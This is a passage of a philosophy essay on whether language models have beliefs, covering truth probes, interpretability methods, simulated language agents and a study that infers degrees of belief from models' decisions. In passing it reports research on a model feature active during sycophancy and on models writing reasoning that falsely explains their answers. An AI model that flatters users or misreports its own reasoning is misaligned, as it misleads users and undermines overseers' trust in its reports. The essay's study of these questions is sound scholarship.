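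Compound sentences can also help. If 60 per cent of people believe A and 60 per cent believe B, as few as 20 per cent may believe both. In that case, a state that marks whatever most people believe would mark A and B separately but not the compound sentence "A and B", which would be incoherent. Researchers can use controversial sentences for this test because they don't need to know whether A or B is true.

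But coherence can't exclude every alternative, the same problem functional-role theories had with rain and wind. A state that recorded the proportion of people who believe each sentence would assign 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and these numbers obey the laws of probability. A state that marked sentences as true according to one consistent encyclopaedia, or in one consistent story, would also be coherent.

Now suppose a state marks the bridge's date as 1850. We could say that the state means "true" and the model has a false belief, or that it means "widely believed" and the model has made no mistake. We faced the same choice with the woman's "X" when she saw the fox, and more data about which sentences the state marks won't settle it.

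How the model uses the state might show whether it marks truth or common belief. Researchers could change the state to mark 1862 and then ask when the bridge was built, whether an army could have crossed it in 1855, and what date most people give. If the first two answers changed and the third didn't, the state would be marking truth. If only the third changed, it would be marking common belief. Researchers could also ask the model to continue a novel set on the bridge in 1855, to see whether the state marks what is true in the real world or only in the current text.

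Herrmann and Levinstein describe a simpler test of use by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a sentence was true or false and replaced activations that seemed to represent truth with ones that seemed to represent falsehood, or the reverse. If this makes the model's answers systematically worse, we have evidence that it was using those activations to judge the sentence. But the test doesn't compare judgements of truth with judgements about popular opinion, so it is better evidence that the state has a role than that it has any particular content.

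### From sentences to attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would only show which of our own sentences the model accepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the more ambitious programme of working out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from its internal workings and, where necessary, its surroundings. This is Lewis's problem about Karl, applied to machines. Ideally, researchers would produce a "thought log", which for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

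To write such a log, researchers would need to know more than which concepts are active. If a model's features for killing and for humans are both active, it might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Knowing the complete proposition wouldn't be enough either, since a model could represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

Chalmers divides the principles for determining content into those that appeal to *information*, or what causes a state, and those that appeal to *use*, or what the state leads to. Causal theories emphasise information and functional-role theories emphasise use. Methods for interpreting language models divide similarly.

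Meng and colleagues (2022) identified internal states by how the model GPT-J uses them. They gave it the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the activations for the tower's name, and found where restoring the original activations did most to bring back the answer "Paris". Researchers can then retrain the layer that seems responsible so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model also outputs advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if the edit had changed a belief. But given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't output "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could normally complete either sentence, so the edit seems to produce a state that plays only part of that belief's role.

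Probes first identify what information a state carries, and researchers can then check the results with interventions, as in the Othello experiment. Feng and colleagues (2024) combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe that detects which name belongs with which country, so that they could read from the activations, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The method recovers whole propositions, but only in a few prescribed forms. Chalmers also notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from belief-like states to goals.

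Sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions, because a model can represent far too many propositions for each to have its own feature. Some features may not even represent concepts. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, and people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the reasoning a model writes out is often a false account of why it produced its answer, so this reasoning is not a reliable thought log.

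To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers suggests studying "generalised" attitudes. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the current temperature and aims for a set one. This is a sensible way to begin the research, but if a thermostat has such attitudes, finding them in a language model is little evidence that it believes things in the way people do.

### Beliefs stored as English sentences

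Some systems keep sentences in files that anyone can read. A language agent combines a language model with a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Park and colleagues (2023) created a simulated town, Smallville, whose residents are language agents. The program records each resident's observations as English sentences in a memory file, selects the relevant ones and passes them to the language model, which plans the resident's day. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town and asked them what they would like to do at the party.

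In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet Fodor's own conditions for having beliefs and desires. In 1987 Fodor required states that we can evaluate semantically, for example as true or false, and that have causal powers and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in a resident's file can be true or false, and they affect what the resident does. We can also predict a resident's behaviour by assuming that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language.

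This is a good argument that the sentences play the belief role. The sentences are also easier to sort into types than brain events, since any two occurrences of "party" in the file are the same string of letters. But Fodor's three conditions presuppose that the states have contents, and the sentences in the file are meaningful to us only by convention. Unless the sentences also have content for the agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't establish that the agents have beliefs. Whether they have such content depends on whether a language model can inherit the reference of the words it learns from.

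A sentence in the file also has no effect until the language model processes it. Suppose the file says the café is open, but the model ignores it and sends the resident elsewhere for coffee because another resident has just said the café is closed. The sentence is still in the file, but it no longer does what a belief does. So whether a stored sentence is a belief depends on how the model uses it, and the use condition applies to files as well as activations.

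Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same conclusion from several other theories. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The resident who plans the party seems to have such dispositions. An interpretationist can point out that the goal of holding a party explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. On Lewis's method, the sentences are good candidates for the roles of belief and desire because the program makes them work roughly as everyday psychology describes.

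On other theories, the agents are less likely to count as having beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing, so on his view an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Theorists who define belief by the detailed workings of the human mind might also deny that the agents have beliefs, because the agents' internal organisation is so different from ours.

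### Predicting decisions from one number

Researchers can also test for beliefs as an interpretationist would, by checking whether a model's answers and decisions are consistent with each other, without looking inside the model.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked each model for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. One decision had no added terms, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came with a minimum probability for acting, a statement of how serious different errors were relative to each other, or the terms of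 a bet.

Suppose a model thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the patient has the disease. A bet that wins two points if the patient has it and loses one point otherwise is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points on average, so the model should decline. If the prize is four points, the bet is worth 0.25 points and the model should accept. An observer who sees only these two decisions can infer that the model's probability is between 20 and 33.3 per cent, and can predict that the model will give an estimate in this range when asked.

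Smolin and Wilder made such inferences statistically. For each case, they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the probability *p*ⱼ of taking action *j* depends on *z* as follows:

log[*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log[*z* / (1 − *z*)], with βⱼ > 0.

A higher *z* therefore always makes the action more likely. The values of α and β can differ between decisions but not between patients. These restrictions matter because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough. Interpretationists faced the same problem with deviant assignments of beliefs and desires.

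The researchers inferred *z* from a model's judgements of probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. For the most capable models, the method also worked on an area, or a way of presenting the decision, that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

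Weaker models also responded more to how the researchers presented a decision. They often needed a higher probability before they would act when the decision was presented as a bet, even when the same choice was best under all three presentations. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities.

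The study covers only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic might point out that a hospital spreadsheet could calculate each patient's risk, compare it with a threshold and pass the kidney test almost perfectly. But the spreadsheet couldn't play Werewolf or forecast experiments. An interpretationist could reasonably treat the models' wider range as a relevant difference, so the results give her good reason to attribute beliefs to the strongest models, at least for decisions like these.

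These results give less support to Fodor's view, which requires an internal state. The number *z* belongs to the researchers' statistical description, and the study doesn't identify anything inside the models that corresponds to it. The researchers prompted the models to reason afresh each time, so a model might have calculated a new probability from the patient's details for every output. To find a common cause, researchers could look for activations that track *z* and test whether changing them alters the later decisions as the formula predicts.

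The results also leave the content of the belief partly open. The model's decisions could fit together equally well whether it was estimating that a patient has kidney disease or that a doctor would diagnose it. To tell these apart, we would need cases in which the model has evidence that the doctors are wrong.

### Which system has the belief?

Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the language model alone, to the model with a set of instructions, or to the model with an entire conversation. To investigate this, Smolin and Wilder gave two of the models 30 cases from each area. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. On average, about half the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model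 was continuing.

A model might conclude in one conversation that a player called Jamie is probably a werewolf, and in another that Jamie probably isn't. The conversations still had something in common, since the researchers could usually predict a model's decisions to some extent from what it had said after a different piece of reasoning. Their predictions were generally better when the statement and the decision followed the same reasoning.

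People also reach different conclusions on different days, but a person can remember her earlier conclusion and ask which one was right. Many conversations with one model can take place at once, and standard models carry no memory from one conversation to another. That is a reason to attribute the conclusion about Jamie to the conversation rather than to the model.

Other beliefs may belong to the model. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs a person keeps while asleep from judgements she is actively making, and suggests that a neural network encodes the lasting beliefs in its weights and the current judgements in its activations. The model could then believe that Paris is the capital of France, while the judgement that Jamie is a werewolf belongs to one conversation.

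In Smallville, the language model alone can't be the believer. The same model generates all the residents' plans, but one resident can know about a party before another has heard of it. The residents differ in their files, so the best candidate for the believer is the language model together with a resident's file and the program that connects them.

Personas are harder to classify. When a user asks a model to answer as someone who thinks the earth is flat, the model may, as Wilder describes, be a platform that simulates agents with different beliefs, or an agent with its own beliefs beneath the personas it adopts. Its activations could help us decide between these. Suppose a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions still marks "The earth is flat" as false while the persona asserts it, and the model relies on that state to plan a flight for the user. The persona is then more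 like an actor's part. If the state instead marks the sentence as true, and the model plans the flight for a flat earth, the case for saying that the persona has the belief is stronger. The answer could differ between models, or between personas of one model.

Functional typing depends on whether we take the believer to be the model or a single conversation. The same activations can have different effects in two conversations because the earlier text is different. If the believer is the model, we have to compare the activations' effects across all its possible conversations to tell whether they belong to one type. If the believer is a single conversation, we only have to compare their effects within it, but we then need another way to match its states with those of other conversations.
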